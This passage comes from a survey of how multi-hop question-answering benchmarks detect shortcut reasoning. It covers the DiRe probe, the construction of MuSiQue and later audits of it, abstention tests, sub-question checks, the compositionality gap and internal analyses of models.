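Fact aggregation can be enough to pass both tests. Asked whether Arthur Conan Doyle or Penelope Lively was born first, a model that looks up the two dates and picks the earlier one would do well on both, because it needs both dates and can easily detect when one is missing. The probe can also err in the other direction on such questions by counting a lucky guess between the two candidates as disconnected reasoning.

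Questions that require logical synthesis raise a different problem. In the example of Ana Lind's travel pass, a careful reader who lacks the circular would call the other two documents sufficient, and the sufficiency test would score the question zero even though the reader reasoned correctly. The test works only when a reader can see that something is missing, such as a birth date. The writer of a question about rules and exceptions could make the gap visible by having the policy state that a circular lists the exceptions.

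The probe also penalises models for using facts learned in training. A model that learned in training that the Cold War began in 1947 can answer the example question from the India fact alone. It has connected two facts, but the probe counts the answer as disconnected. Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge that this is unfair, but they think the sufficiency test reduces the problem, because a model that connects facts will have an advantage in judging whether the text is complete. That advantage depends on the model judging the text alone. If it also uses what it learned in training, it may reasonably judge that the text is enough.

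### Training models to lower the score

After researchers had a score for disconnected reasoning, they tried to train models to reduce it. *Counterfactual Multihop QA* (Guo, Gong and Lai, 2022) gave a model three versions of each input during training: the full text, one paragraph surrounded by random paragraphs from other questions, and the full text with that paragraph's words partly scrambled. The model had to reach the right output by adding up its results on all three. The two damaged versions are meant to account for whatever a model can get from part of the text, so that the full version has to supply the rest. When answering new questions, the model uses only the full version.

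The results for answers were mixed. In the table below, the systems DFGN and HGN represent the links between paragraphs as a graph. The last column is the ordinary score minus the DiRe score, and Guo and colleagues treat this difference as a measure of real multi-hop reasoning.

| Model | Ordinary F1, before and after | DiRe F1, before and after | Difference, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 74.2, 74.0 | 47.5, 45.5 | 26.7, 28.5 |
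| XLNet | 76.2, 75.9 | 50.3, 49.8 | 25.9, 26.1 |
| DFGN | 71.7, 73.3 | 44.5, 48.3 | 27.2, 25.0 |
| HGN | 73.3, 70.9 | 47.0, 41.1 | 26.3, 29.8 |

The method had a larger effect on supporting facts. BERT's DiRe score for sentences fell from 64.1 to 54.6, and the share of questions for which it could assemble exactly the right two paragraphs from separate runs fell from 17.3% to 3.7%. XLNet's difference of 25.9 is well above the 17.5 that Trivedi and colleagues found, possibly because Guo and colleagues first filtered out the less relevant paragraphs. DiRe scores from different papers are therefore hard to compare.

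*Single Sequence Prediction over Reasoning Graphs for Multi-hop QA* (Ramesh, Sreedhar and Hu, 2023) changed the model's design instead. Its system, SeqGraph, links each name in a paragraph to the paragraph about that person or thing. Before answering, it writes out the titles and sentences it used. At the larger of two model sizes, a model that wrote only the answer had a DiRe score of 53.5. Writing out the titles and sentences as well lowered the score to 48.8, and adding the links lowered it to 45.7. SeqGraph also had the highest ordinary F1 of the three, at 81.6.

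A model may not follow the reasoning path it writes out. When asked which creature of American folklore gained notoriety in 1964, the version without links correctly answered "Dewey Lake Monster", but its path began with the wrong article, one about a sea monster called Chessie. SeqGraph gave the right path but the wrong answer, "Bigfoot".

A lower DiRe score is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a model can score low by doing badly whenever a paragraph is missing. A model that produced nonsense whenever it saw fewer than ten paragraphs would score zero, but could still use every shortcut on the full text. Trivedi and colleagues guarded against something like this by training their models further on a few of the probe's questions. Guo and colleagues used those questions only for testing, so their results may partly reflect how their models handle incomplete text.

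Lei, Li and colleagues (2025), in *FactCG*, applied the idea to fact-checking models, which judge whether a document supports a claim. They collected claims that need at least two sentences of evidence, then deleted sentences so that the document no longer supported the claim. A verdict counted as connected only if the model accepted the claim with the full document and rejected it after the deletion. This test is stricter than the DiRe probe because the model must change its verdict when a single piece of evidence is removed.

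Lei and colleagues trained a fact-checker on claims that link several facts and compared it with an earlier one, MiniCheck, built on the same three language models. The share of correct full-document verdicts that were connected was higher for the new model in all three pairs, in one case 54% compared with 34%. But in that case, each model got 24.4% of all claims right in both conditions. The new model's share was higher because it accepted only about 45% of the supported claims on the full documents, while MiniCheck accepted about 71%. The gain on another base model is more convincing, because the proportion of all claims judged correctly in both conditions rose from 26.5% to 33.9%. Lei and colleagues conclude that about half of the reasoning was still disconnected.

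*Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (2026) describes a more direct method, which penalises a model during training for keeping its verdict after the evidence is removed. For example, a model checking the claim that Queen is a British rock band formed in London has to change its verdict when the supporting sentence is removed, even if it learned from training that the claim is true.

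### Models that remember the answer

Large language models know far more than XLNet did, so the unfairness that Trivedi and colleagues described as a side issue in 2020 is now central. In *Search Engines Never Say No*, Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) measured how much current models can do from memory alone. They let models search 21 million Wikipedia passages for the answers to 300 HotpotQA bridge questions. They then repeated the test after deleting all passages from the needed articles and any other passage that contained the answer, so that models could answer correctly only from memory.

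| Model | Right, with evidence | Right, evidence deleted | Abstained, evidence deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58.3% | 41.3% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.0% | 28.3% | 2.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54.0% | 9.3% | 40.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 32.0% | 3.3% | 41.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 28.0% | 3.3% | 12.3% |

The scoring looked for an exact string in the reply, so it probably missed some right answers. Even so, Opus 5.5 got about 70% as many questions right without evidence as with it. The DiRe probe removes only half the evidence at a time, so Opus 5.5 would probably score high for disconnected reasoning on these questions even if it connected its sources perfectly whenever it had to. The same doubt applies to the HotpotQA experiment of Tao and colleagues. On ordinary Wikipedia questions, this kind of test can no longer distinguish a model that skips a step from one that fills it in from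 memory.

In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had Gemini 1.5 Pro label whether the text supplied with a question was enough to answer it. Its labels were 93% accurate on 115 difficult examples. When the text was not enough, the leading models of the time still answered correctly 35% to 62% of the time.

Some of these answers were guesses between two options, and many came from memory. Others combined memory with the text. One question asks who first voiced the character whose series includes the game *Mickey's Safari in Letterland*. The text describes the game and separately names Walt Disney as the voice of Mickey Mouse, but it does not connect the two. A model that answers "Walt Disney" has inferred from the title that the game belongs to the Mickey Mouse series. This is connected reasoning in the ordinary sense, but a test that requires the model to decline to answer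 would count it as a failure.

### Abstention as a test

A natural equivalent of the sufficiency test for today's models is to remove evidence and see whether the model declines to answer. The results are hard to interpret because declining is optional for a chat model, whereas XLNet had to give a verdict on every text.

Trivedi and colleagues gave a model credit for a question only if it answered correctly with the evidence and declined to answer without it. If we scored the models in the table above this way, Opus 5.5 could score at most 2.0%, because it abstained on only 2.0% of the questions without evidence. Qwen3-32B could score up to 32.0%, although it answered far fewer questions correctly. When Chandradevan and colleagues added an instruction to answer "unknown" without supporting evidence, Opus 5.5's abstention rate rose to 20.0%, and so did its maximum score. The instruction is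 unlikely to have changed how well the model connects facts, so most of the difference must come from its willingness to abstain.

Other models responded more to the search tool than to the instruction. When the tool returned a message that it had found no reliable results, Haiku 4.5 abstained on 80.3% of the questions, up from 40.7%, while Opus 5.5's abstention rate rose only from 2.0% to 4.7%.

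A model can also recognise that evidence is missing and still answer. Joren and colleagues found Gemini 1.5 Pro accurate at labelling insufficient text, yet it abstained on only 18.6% of questions when it had a text to consult, compared with all of them when it had none. A test of whether a model can tell that evidence is missing should therefore ask it directly, as Trivedi and colleagues did, rather than infer this from how often it abstains.

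Studies also differ in what they count as abstaining. Chandradevan and colleagues looked for phrases such as "I don't know". For unclear questions, *AbstentionBench* (2025) also accepts a reply that asks for clarification or sets out several perspectives.

Benchmarks also differ in whether they pair each unanswerable question with an answerable version. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) makes each unanswerable linguistic puzzle by deleting one example from a solvable one, so a researcher can see whether the deletion changed the model's behaviour. Many earlier benchmarks have unanswerable questions without matching answerable versions, so a model that is simply cautious does well on them.

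*HopRefusalBench* (Xie, Sun and colleagues, 2026) made abstention a closer test of connected reasoning by controlling where a chain breaks. Each of its 889 questions has a flaw at the first step, in the middle or at the end. An invented example of a break in the middle is "Who was mayor of the city where the director of *Jaws* won an Olympic medal?" The first step leads to Steven Spielberg, but he never won an Olympic medal, so there is no city or mayor to find. Models got credit only if they declined, asked for clarification or qualified their answer for the right reason.

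Qwen3.5-397B, the best of ten models, succeeded on 42.9% of the questions when it could search. Its success rate was 55.4% when the flaw was in the last step, but only 31.2% when it was in the middle and 29.6% when it was in the first step. The other nine models also did best on flaws at the end. One would expect this from a model that goes straight to the last step, since it would notice a problem there and miss any earlier one. But one would also expect it from a model that follows the whole chain and finds an early flaw, but continues because the rest of the question prompts it to.

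Two details favour the second explanation, at least in part. When the models declined, between 85% and 98% of each model's refusals gave the right reason, so they usually understood the flaw once they acted on it. Xie and colleagues also hadn't told the models that they could decline. Search lowered the success rate in nine of the ten models, and it overturned between a fifth and two thirds of the correct refusals that the models had given without it.

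## Composing questions so that each step needs the one before

A year after publishing the DiRe probe, which detects shortcuts in existing questions, the same group tried to write questions without shortcuts. *MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) traces many of HotpotQA's shortcuts to its workers writing each question directly from two paragraphs, without a check that the second step needed the first.

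MuSiQue starts with single-hop questions that have known answers, joins those that fit together, and uses a model to test each join before anyone writes the final question.

### The question graph

A question graph is a diagram of a question's steps, with an arrow from each step to the steps that depend on its result. The simplest MuSiQue graph has two steps. To answer "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?", a reader finds that the president was Sam Nujoma, then that Hifikepunye Pohamba succeeded him.

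Longer graphs can branch. One question asks when the people who captured Malakoff came to the region where Philipsburg is located. On one branch, Philipsburg is the capital of Saint Martin, which is in the Caribbean. On the other, the people who captured Malakoff were the French. The last step, finding when the French came to the Caribbean (1625), needs the results of both branches.

Trivedi and colleagues want questions in which you can't do a step correctly unless you have the result of every step that leads into it. They use a short probability argument to show why this matters more as questions have more steps.

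Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p when it has the earlier results, and success on each step is independent of the others. If it takes all k steps, it answers correctly with probability at most pᵏ. With p = 0.9, that is 81% for two steps, 73% for three and 66% for four. But the model could also guess the last step without the earlier results, with a probability of success r that doesn't depend on the number of steps. If r is 70%, the model does better by taking every step of a two-step or three-step question, but on a four-step question it does better by guessing. Adding steps therefore makes guessing more attractive if r stays the same. To reward a model for taking every step, a question writer has to keep r below pᵏ.

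### The MuSiQue condition

Trivedi and colleagues turned this aim into a test that a computer can run. Let M be a strong question-answering model, C the text supplied with the question, qᵢ a sub-question and aᵢ its answer. A question meets the MuSiQue condition if both of these hold:

M(qᵢ with aⱼ masked, C) ≠ aᵢ, for every arrow from qⱼ to qᵢ

M(qᵢ, no text) ≠ aᵢ, for every sub-question qᵢ

The first line requires the model M to fail each sub-question when the earlier answer is hidden, even though it has the text. In the example, M would see "Who succeeded [hidden]?" along with the paragraphs, and should not be able to find Pohamba. The second line requires M to fail each sub-question without the text, which rules out sub-questions it can answer from memory. Both lines depend on M, so a question can meet the condition for one model and fail it for a better one.

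### From single questions to a benchmark

The construction has eight steps:

1. Clean the single-hop questions, which come from five existing datasets based on Wikipedia, including SQuAD. Discard any question that none of five trained models can answer even partly, because its reference answer is probably wrong. Discard any question whose answer does not appear in its paragraph.
2. Join pairs. Two questions fit together if the answer to the first is a named entity that the second one mentions, the second answer does not appear in the first question, and the two come from different paragraphs. Three automatic checks test whether the name means the same thing in both places.
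3. Filter out pairs that break the MuSiQue condition.
4. Combine the surviving pairs into graphs of two to four steps, limiting how often any name or single-hop question recurs.
5. Divide the questions into training, validation and test sets so that the training set shares no sub-question, sub-answer or supporting paragraph with the other two.
6. Give each question 20 paragraphs, including distractors. To find these, search with the sub-questions after removing the intermediate answers. Search only among the paragraphs that belong to other single-hop questions, so that distractors look like the paragraphs a reader needs.
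7. Have crowd workers confirm that the links are correct and write one natural question for each graph.
8. Make an unanswerable twin of each question by choosing one sub-question and supplying only paragraphs that do not contain its answer.

The workers rejected about 8% of the links they checked, and writing the questions cost about $11,000. The dataset has 24,814 answerable questions, of which 16,899 have two hops, 5,910 have three and 2,005 have four. Their graphs come in six shapes. Including the unanswerable twins, there are about 50,000 questions. One of the researchers checked 50 of these by hand and agreed with the answerable or unanswerable label in 45 cases.

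The filter in step 3 is looser than the condition. Trivedi and colleagues had Longformer, a language model from 2020, attempt the questions. They kept a first sub-question if the model's average F1 without the text was below 50. They kept a later sub-question, with the earlier answer hidden, if the average F1 was at most 25, or at most 75 when the model did not reliably find the right paragraph. Only 26.5% of the later sub-questions passed, which shows that questions that can be joined rarely depend on each other. When they trained models on the finished benchmark and ran the filter on its validation questions, 79.0% of the later sub-questions passed, so about a fifth still had a shortcut by the filter's standard.

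MuSiQue also applies the test without text only to first sub-questions, on the reasoning that the other test would already remove some of the later ones. As a result, some later steps can still be answered without the text. One MuSiQue question asks what currency people use where Billy Giles died. A reader needs the text to learn that he died in Belfast, but many people can answer the rest from memory because they know that Belfast is in Northern Ireland, which uses the pound sterling.

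### Results in 2021

Trivedi and colleagues compared MuSiQue with HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, training the models on about 20,000 questions from each. The table gives F1 for answers.

| | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 84.5 | 83.2 | 78.0 |
| Best model | 74.9 | 79.8 | 49.8 |
| Gap between people and best model | 9.6 | 3.4 | 28.2 |
| Model that reads one paragraph | 64.8 | 60.1 | 32.0 |
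| Model that sees only the question | 19.6 | 27.0 | 4.6 |
| DiRe score | 68.8 | 63.4 | 37.8 |

MuSiQue was clearly harder for models, and a model that could read only one paragraph lost about half its score. But the DiRe scores are less impressive than they look, because the model they come from had an ordinary F1 of only 74.9 on HotpotQA, 79.5 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 47.3 on MuSiQue. Disconnected reasoning could therefore account for about 92%, 80% and 80% of its score, respectively. By this measure, a right answer on MuSiQue was no better evidence of connected reasoning than one on 2WikiMultiHopQA. The probe may be somewhat unfair to MuSiQue, because longer questions give a model more chances to succeed by luck.

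The scores by length fit the probability argument. One model first drew the question graph, then answered the sub-questions in order, filling in each answer as it went. Its F1 was 57.9 on two-hop questions, 47.9 on three-hop questions and 28.1 on four-hop questions. Another model read everything at once and answered without explicit steps, and its F1 stayed around 42 at every length. A flat score would be expected from a model that does not depend on the intermediate steps, though F1 is not a probability and there were only about 400 four-hop questions.

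Trivedi and colleagues also left out parts of the construction to see which ones mattered. Without the filter, the single-paragraph model's F1 rose from 32.0 to 59.2. When they divided the questions between training and test sets at random, its F1 rose to 85.1, and a model given the paragraphs but not the question reached 69.5. Limiting overlap between the sets therefore did more than the filter to prevent shortcuts for models trained on the benchmark. It helps much less with today's large language models, which usually aren't trained on MuSiQue's training set but may have been trained on the Wikipedia articles behind its questions.

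The unanswerable twins were the strictest test because Trivedi and colleagues scored them as they had in their earlier sufficiency test. On the test set, the single-paragraph model's F1 fell from 35.7 to 2.3, while the best model's fell from 52.3 to 34.8.

### Current models

Tao and colleagues gave 790 MuSiQue questions to three models from mid-2026, which answered between 86.1% and 88.7% correctly. These figures are accuracy, so they are not directly comparable with the human F1 score of 78.0, but little of the 28-point gap between people and models can be left.

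The condition also holds less well than it used to. When Tao and colleagues removed one needed paragraph, the models still answered 65.4% of the questions correctly, compared with 87.3% when they removed an irrelevant one. Removing a needed paragraph made models miss only 27.4% of the questions they had answered correctly with the full text. That share was 16.6% for HotpotQA and 17.0% for 2WikiMultiHopQA, so MuSiQue's construction still makes a modest difference.

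Memory probably explains much of this. *Hi-Q* (2026), a paper on a multi-hop search system, reports scores for models that saw only the questions. On MuSiQue, GPT-4o-mini had an F1 of 21.7 and GPT-5 had 37.6. In 2021, the question-only model scored 4.6, and the model that could read one paragraph scored 32.0. When GPT-5 rewrote sub-questions for the search system, it often filled in intermediate names that the search had not found.

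MuSiQue remains harder for systems that have to find the evidence themselves. The search system in *Hi-Q*, using GPT-4o-mini, reached an F1 of 57.2 when searching a pool of the benchmark's needed paragraphs and distractors, and 50.6 when searching a much larger collection. In the smaller pool, its F1 fell from 64.3 on two-hop questions to 55.2 on three-hop and 39.2 on four-hop questions.

Results from the same system are some of the best evidence that later steps in MuSiQue questions depend on earlier ones. The system normally answers sub-questions in order and puts each answer into the next search. Without this ordering, its F1 fell by only 2.5 points on HotpotQA, but by 14.0 on MuSiQue and 23.4 on 2WikiMultiHopQA. A search for the successor of an unnamed president is unlikely to find the right article, even if a reader given that article might guess the answer. The dependence that Trivedi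 and colleagues built into MuSiQue can therefore matter for finding articles even when it isn't needed to answer the question from them.

A model can also recover the graph and still get the answer wrong. *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) scored nine models separately on the graph's arrows and on the answers. Within one model family, the two scores moved in opposite directions as the models got larger. The prompt can affect the arrow scores a lot. With one prompt, Qwen3-8B drew graphs with unconnected parts for 47.2% of the questions, apparently because it copied the example in the prompt. With another prompt, its arrow score recovered to about 92 out of 100.

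### Errors in the questions

Joining questions also joins their errors. If 5% of single-hop questions have a flaw, about 19% of four-hop questions will contain at least one, which is why the researchers cleaned the pool so carefully. Later audits have still found many problems:

- An audit in *ConRAG* (2026) found that 312 of 2,066 validation questions, or 15%, had at least one link that none of the marked paragraphs supported. In 163 of them, the missing link was to the person or thing that the question starts from.
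- For *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering* (2026), a language model judged whether a marked paragraph answers its sub-question. It did so for 81.7% of the 3,275 steps at which the search system had found that paragraph.
- In *Hi-Q*, the researchers examined 100 cases in which their system had found the evidence insufficient. They traced 14 to errors in the benchmark.
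- In *Making Long-Context Language Models Better Multi-Hop Reasoners* (2024), a graduate student checked 100 questions from a dataset derived from MuSiQue and found that matching keywords was enough to answer 9 of them.

These figures measure different things, so adding them would be a mistake. The judge may also have been too strict, since a reader can answer a question from a paragraph with the help of its title or a little background knowledge. Even so, if about a tenth or more of the questions are flawed, differences of a few points between models scoring near 88% may reflect which of the benchmark's errors each model happens to share.

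Ambiguity may be more common in questions with more hops. *MARCH* (2025) used several language models to label MuSiQue's training questions as ambiguous or unambiguous. In samples of 1,000 from each group, the ambiguous questions averaged 2.44 hops and the unambiguous ones 2.07. A phrase such as "the region where Philipsburg is located" could mean an island or the whole Caribbean, and each extra step gives a writer another chance to use such a phrase. Some of the fall in scores from two hops to four may therefore come from unclear questions rather than longer reasoning.

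### Newer ways to build the questions

Several recent projects still join sub-questions but have language models do the writing. HopWeaver, by Shen and colleagues, needs only a collection of documents. It picks a name from one document and searches for a second document that adds something new about it. A language model writes one sub-question whose answer is the name and another that mentions the name, then merges them without revealing the name. If the merged question has a shortcut, the system discards the second document and tries the next. Shen and colleagues check the finished questions by comparing how well models answer them with and without the documents. This resembles the second line of the MuSiQue condition, but it tests the whole question rather than each step.

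Brehme and Jatowt (2026), in *Automating Multi-Hop RAG Evaluation via TRIAD*, designed a similar system for organisations that want to test search tools on their own documents. A language model checks whether any single passage is enough to answer a new question and, if so, sends the question back for rewriting. Of 600 questions for each of two collections, 478 and 481 passed. People checked 100 questions from each collection and found that 85% of those from MuSiQue's documents and 91% of those from HotpotQA's needed all their passages. Needing several passages is a weaker requirement than the MuSiQue condition. "Which city is larger, Paris or Berlin?" passes because it needs two passages, although neither lookup depends on the other. Brehme and Jatowt include such questions on purpose, but a score on the whole set mixes fact aggregation with chained lookup.

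Other researchers choose the evidence before anyone writes a question. In *Scaling Multi-Hop Training Data via Graph-Constrained Path Selection*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) generated training data from legal contracts, where an answer may depend on a definition, an obligation and an exception in separate clauses. A program linked clauses on related but not nearly identical topics into paths, and a language model wrote a question and answer for each path. With the paths chosen in advance, the share of outputs that passed a quality check rose from 22.0% to 94.5%, and the usable data grew from about 18,000 examples to 80,000.

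The quality check covered only the format of the output, not whether the answer followed from the clauses. The links show only that two clauses concern similar topics, while an arrow in MuSiQue requires the answer to one question to appear in the next. With equal amounts of data, models trained on the carefully chosen paths did no better than models trained on random ones. Training on all 80,000 examples raised one model's F1 from 21.7 to 38.6 on questions about contracts, answered without access to the contracts, but by only about half a point on HotpotQA. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model had mostly learned the style of legal answers rather than a general skill at multi-hop reasoning.

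The clearest tightening of MuSiQue is Tao and colleagues' rewritten version, which uses invented names and adds a false path for every step. On the 790 questions, removing a needed piece of evidence prevented the right answer 94.4% of the time, up from 27.4% before the rewrite, while accuracy with the full text remained between 68.5% and 83.5%. Between 64% and 70% of the models' wrong answers were the ends of the planned false paths, so most errors came from following a wrong relation.

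In a test on 73 of the original questions, removing evidence prevented the right answer 23.3% of the time. Rewriting the needed facts with invented names raised this to 57.9%, and adding the false paths raised it to 91.3%. The false paths do roughly what the MuSiQue filter was meant to do, which is to make a step hard to complete without the earlier result. They do this by changing the text rather than by relying on one model's failure.

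### Every step is still a lookup

Even a perfect version of this method would guarantee only that the steps depend on each other, not that any of them is an inference. MuSiQue stores 2,304 of its 6,404 validation sub-questions in a shorthand such as "Green >> performer", which asks for the performer of the album *Green*. Each of these names a thing and one of its properties, and the answer is a piece of text in a paragraph. When the next sub-question needs that answer, the reader fills in a blank with it.

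The construction excludes anything more complicated. The travel-pass question about Ana Lind would fail at the first step of the pipeline, because the answer, 60, does not appear in any document. It would also break the joining rule, which requires the result passed between steps to be a named entity. The staff circular adds an exception that lowers an age limit by six years, and substituting names can't apply that exception. Branching graphs have the same limit. The question about Malakoff and Philipsburg combines two results only by putting "the French" and "the Caribbean" into the same lookup.

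Errors on MuSiQue also tend to come from searching for facts rather than combining them. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) examined 100 wrong answers from a small model that could search. In 48, the search had returned an unhelpful passage, while only 12 were multi-hop reasoning errors. A better search tool could therefore raise a system's MuSiQue score considerably without improving its reasoning.

A high score on MuSiQue is thus evidence of chained lookup, provided the model could not have filled in the steps from memory. Some questions also require inference, because Trivedi and colleagues encouraged the workers to leave steps implicit. Answering the question about Billy Giles, for example, requires assuming that people in Belfast use the currency of Northern Ireland. But such inferences are small, and the construction method does not control how many there are.

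The limit comes from the joining rule and the choice of single-hop questions, not from the MuSiQue condition, which could also apply to steps that require rules. For the travel pass, a question writer could hide the circular's exception and check that a strong model no longer gets the right age. A careful model would then answer 66 instead of 60, so the question would pass. Unlike the sufficiency test, the condition does not depend on the model noticing that information is missing.

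## Checking intermediate answers and ruling out memory

Each step of a MuSiQue question is a single-hop question with a known answer, so researchers can ask a model the steps as well as the full question. If the model answers the full question correctly but gets a step wrong, it probably did not follow the intended chain. If it gets everything right, it may still have remembered the answers from training. To rule that out, researchers change the names or facts so that memory no longer helps. Neither check is enough alone, because a model can also use a shortcut to answer from a text about invented people.

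### Four possible outcomes

Tang, Ng and Tung (2020) tested three of the best HotpotQA systems of the time on 1,000 bridge questions. A program split each question into two sub-questions, which people checked and corrected. One question asks for the year of a Guns N' Roses promo for a movie in which Arnold Schwarzenegger plays an ex-detective from New York. The first sub-question asks for the movie (*End of Days*), and the second asks when the band performed a promo for *End of Days* (1999). In their illustration, a system answers the full question correctly but answers the first sub-question with *True Lies*.

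The table gives the results for DFGN, one of the three systems, and a possible interpretation of each outcome. Tang and colleagues counted an answer as correct if its wording largely matched the reference answer.

| | Full question right | Full question wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Both steps right | 363 questions: the system may have followed the chain | 42 questions: it had both facts but did not combine them |
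| At least one step wrong | 348 questions: it may have used a shortcut, memory or another route | 247 questions: the missing step may explain the failure |

DFGN answered 711 full questions correctly but got at least one step wrong in 348 (49%) of them. The share was 38% and 39% for the other two systems. With exact matching, it was between 50% and 60% for all three, although some of the extra failures were only differences in wording.

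Tang and colleagues conclude that the systems often matched words near the answer instead of going through the steps. This fits the 164 cases in which DFGN missed only the first step, since a system that goes straight to the last step doesn't need the movie's name. It fits the other 184 less well, because in those DFGN failed the second sub-question, which includes the movie's name and has the same answer as the full question. DFGN may have relied on words that only the full question contains, or it may have handled short questions poorly after training on HotpotQA's long ones. A wrong answer to a sub-question can therefore result from an unfamiliar question format as well as from a skipped inference.

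### Generative models in 2022

The HotpotQA systems copied their answers from a text, but Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Improving Zero-shot Multi-hop Reasoning in Generative Question Answering*, ran the same check on two models that write their answers. UnifiedQA answered from memory, while RAG received passages that contained the answer to each step. In one example, a model correctly answers "Atlanta" when asked which part of Georgia the artist who recorded "Party Ain't Over" lives in, but names Chris Brown instead of Usher when asked who recorded the song. A model can easily guess Atlanta from the mention of Georgia, without knowing the artist.

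On ComplexWebQuestions, a benchmark of two-step questions, about 47% of UnifiedQA's right answers and 40% of RAG's came with at least one wrong step. These counts support a weaker claim than Jiang and colleagues' conclusion that the models' success on multi-hop questions was "largely a result of taking shortcuts".

The share of right answers that came with a wrong step also varied by question type. It was only about a quarter for chained lookups, but for intersections it was 62% for UnifiedQA and 72% for RAG. One intersection question asks which team that won Super Bowl XLIV Reggie Bush was on in 2011. Its first sub-question asks for Bush's teams, and the reference answer lists the Miami Dolphins and the New Orleans Saints. A model that names only the Saints gets this step wrong because the scoring requires the complete list. But it can still answer the full question by recalling that the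 Saints won that Super Bowl and that Bush played for them. The check counts this valid route as a failure of reasoning. It is more informative for chained lookups, which usually have only one sensible order.

### The compositionality gap

The top right cell of the table, where a model gets the steps right but the full question wrong, has its own measure. Press and colleagues introduced it in 2022 as the compositionality gap, after finding that models in the GPT-3 family often failed two-step questions about celebrities and other encyclopedic facts even when they knew both facts. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, define it as follows:

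compositionality gap = questions with all steps right but the full answer wrong / questions with all steps right

For DFGN this is 42 / 405, or about 10%. However, DFGN had the text in front of it. Khandelwal and Pavlick gave their models no text, so the models had to know both facts and combine them. A typical task gives the title of a book and asks for the year its author was born. They prompted each model with ten solved examples and then the new input, with no instruction to reason step by step. The results cover four tasks with 100 examples each:

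| Models compared | Compositionality gap |
|---|---|
| Llama 3, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters | 72% to 39% |
| OLMo 2, from 1 billion to 32 billion parameters | 74% to 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 | 41% and 31% |
| GPT-4o and the reasoning model o4-mini | 49% and 18% |

Larger models had smaller gaps, but the improvement slowed with size, and the gap did not shrink between the 70-billion- and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3. Reasoning models, which can write out intermediate steps before answering, did better, so much of the gap may come from having to take two steps at once. That explanation is hard to confirm for o4-mini because OpenAI has not published how it works.

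The gap helps benchmark designers distinguish missing knowledge from a failure to connect facts. A low score on two-step questions could mean either, and a model that doesn't know who wrote a book needs a different fix from one that knows the author but can't use the name in the second step.

### What happens inside the model

Asking the sub-questions separately can't show whether a model used those answers when it answered the full question. Khandelwal and Pavlick looked for evidence of such use inside a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. A language model processes text through a series of layers, and a method called the logit lens translates the model's internal state at each layer into the words closest to it. A researcher can then see whether the intermediate answer appears before the final one.

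For some tasks, the intermediate answer appeared inside the model before the final one. When the model had to give the Spanish for the opposite of an English word, the English opposite appeared in the middle layers and the Spanish word after it. To get from "bogus" to "auténtico", for example, the model would pass through "authentic". But when it had to give the birth year of a film's director, the director could not be detected before the year appeared, so the model had apparently gone straight from the film to the year.

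In 82% of examples, the signal for the intermediate answer was either very weak or strong. The model was only slightly more likely to answer correctly on tasks where the signal was strong, so the direct route, which skips the intermediate answer, often works. The direct route was most common in tasks where a single fixed shift in the model's numerical representation of words leads from the input to roughly the right answer.

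This limits what the top left cell of the table can show. Khandelwal and Pavlick examined the film task only on examples where the model answered both steps and the full question correctly. The sub-question check would count all of these examples as sound, yet the model apparently did not use the director's name.

Failing to detect the name does not prove it was absent, but a second way of decoding the model's state and an experiment that altered that state gave similar results. The bigger question is whether the finding applies to much larger models that write out their reasoning. The written steps are easier to check, but they may not be the ones that led to the answer. *Deep Reasoning in General Purpose Agents via Structured Meta-Cognition* (2026) cites several studies in which models were unfaithful to their own written reasoning.

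### Finding the step that fails

A model's wrong final answer to a four-step question doesn't show which step went wrong. Two benchmarks from 2026 supply intermediate questions so that researchers can find out.

Gu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Omanic*, built OmanicBench from 967 four-step questions. They started with two-step questions from MuSiQue and had a language model add two more steps from a database of Wikipedia facts. At least one step in each question has to involve calculation or counting. Ten students spent about 300 hours checking and correcting the questions, sub-questions and answers. One question reads roughly as follows: in the country of the author of *Candida*, which party was founded as many years before 1968 as there are ways to choose three people from seven? The steps are:

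1. Bernard Shaw wrote *Candida*.
2. He was a citizen of Ireland.
3. There are 35 ways to choose three people from seven.
4. The Irish party founded 35 years before 1968, in 1933, is Fine Gael.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest, at 73.1%, when it reasoned step by step. Models choose from four options, and in this example all four are Irish parties, so a model can skip Shaw and Ireland even though the question graph makes the last step depend on them. The options probably help in other ways too. GPT-5.4, also reasoning step by step, chose correctly 70.8% of the time, but without options its answer matched the correct one exactly only 27.1% of the time. Some of that difference comes from requiring an exact match.

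Gu, Tong and colleagues grouped the questions by how many of the four steps a model got wrong when asked about each separately. When a model got every step right, it answered about 60% of the full questions correctly when answering directly, and 21.9 points more when reasoning step by step. The compositionality gap was therefore about 40% without written reasoning and 18% with it, although some of the right answers must have been guesses among four options. When three steps were wrong, step-by-step reasoning made no difference, since it helps a model combine facts it knows but can't supply missing ones.

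To locate errors along the chain, Gu, Tong and colleagues tested each step in two ways. In independent evaluation, the model was given the correct answers to the earlier steps. In chain evaluation, it had to use its own earlier answers, so a mistake could carry over. When models answered directly, they got the fourth step wrong 33.0% of the time in the chain and 28.3% of the time when given the correct earlier answers. Most failures at the fourth step therefore happened even with the right inputs, because this last step was harder than the others. The researchers nevertheless stress that errors build up along the chain.

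*AgenticRAGTracer* (You, Yu and Zhang, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 1,305 questions for agents that search for their evidence. It has comparison questions and chained questions, each with two, three or four hops. The researchers built the longer questions by extending shorter ones, so they can use the shorter versions to see how far along the chain a model gets.

GPT-5 scored 48.4% exact match on two-hop chained questions but only 22.6% on four-hop ones. The four-hop group has just 84 questions, so the true score there could plausibly be between about 15% and 33%. A language model that accepted different wordings judged 39.3% of GPT-5's answers correct. GPT-5 is a 2025 model, so these scores don't show what the best current models can do.

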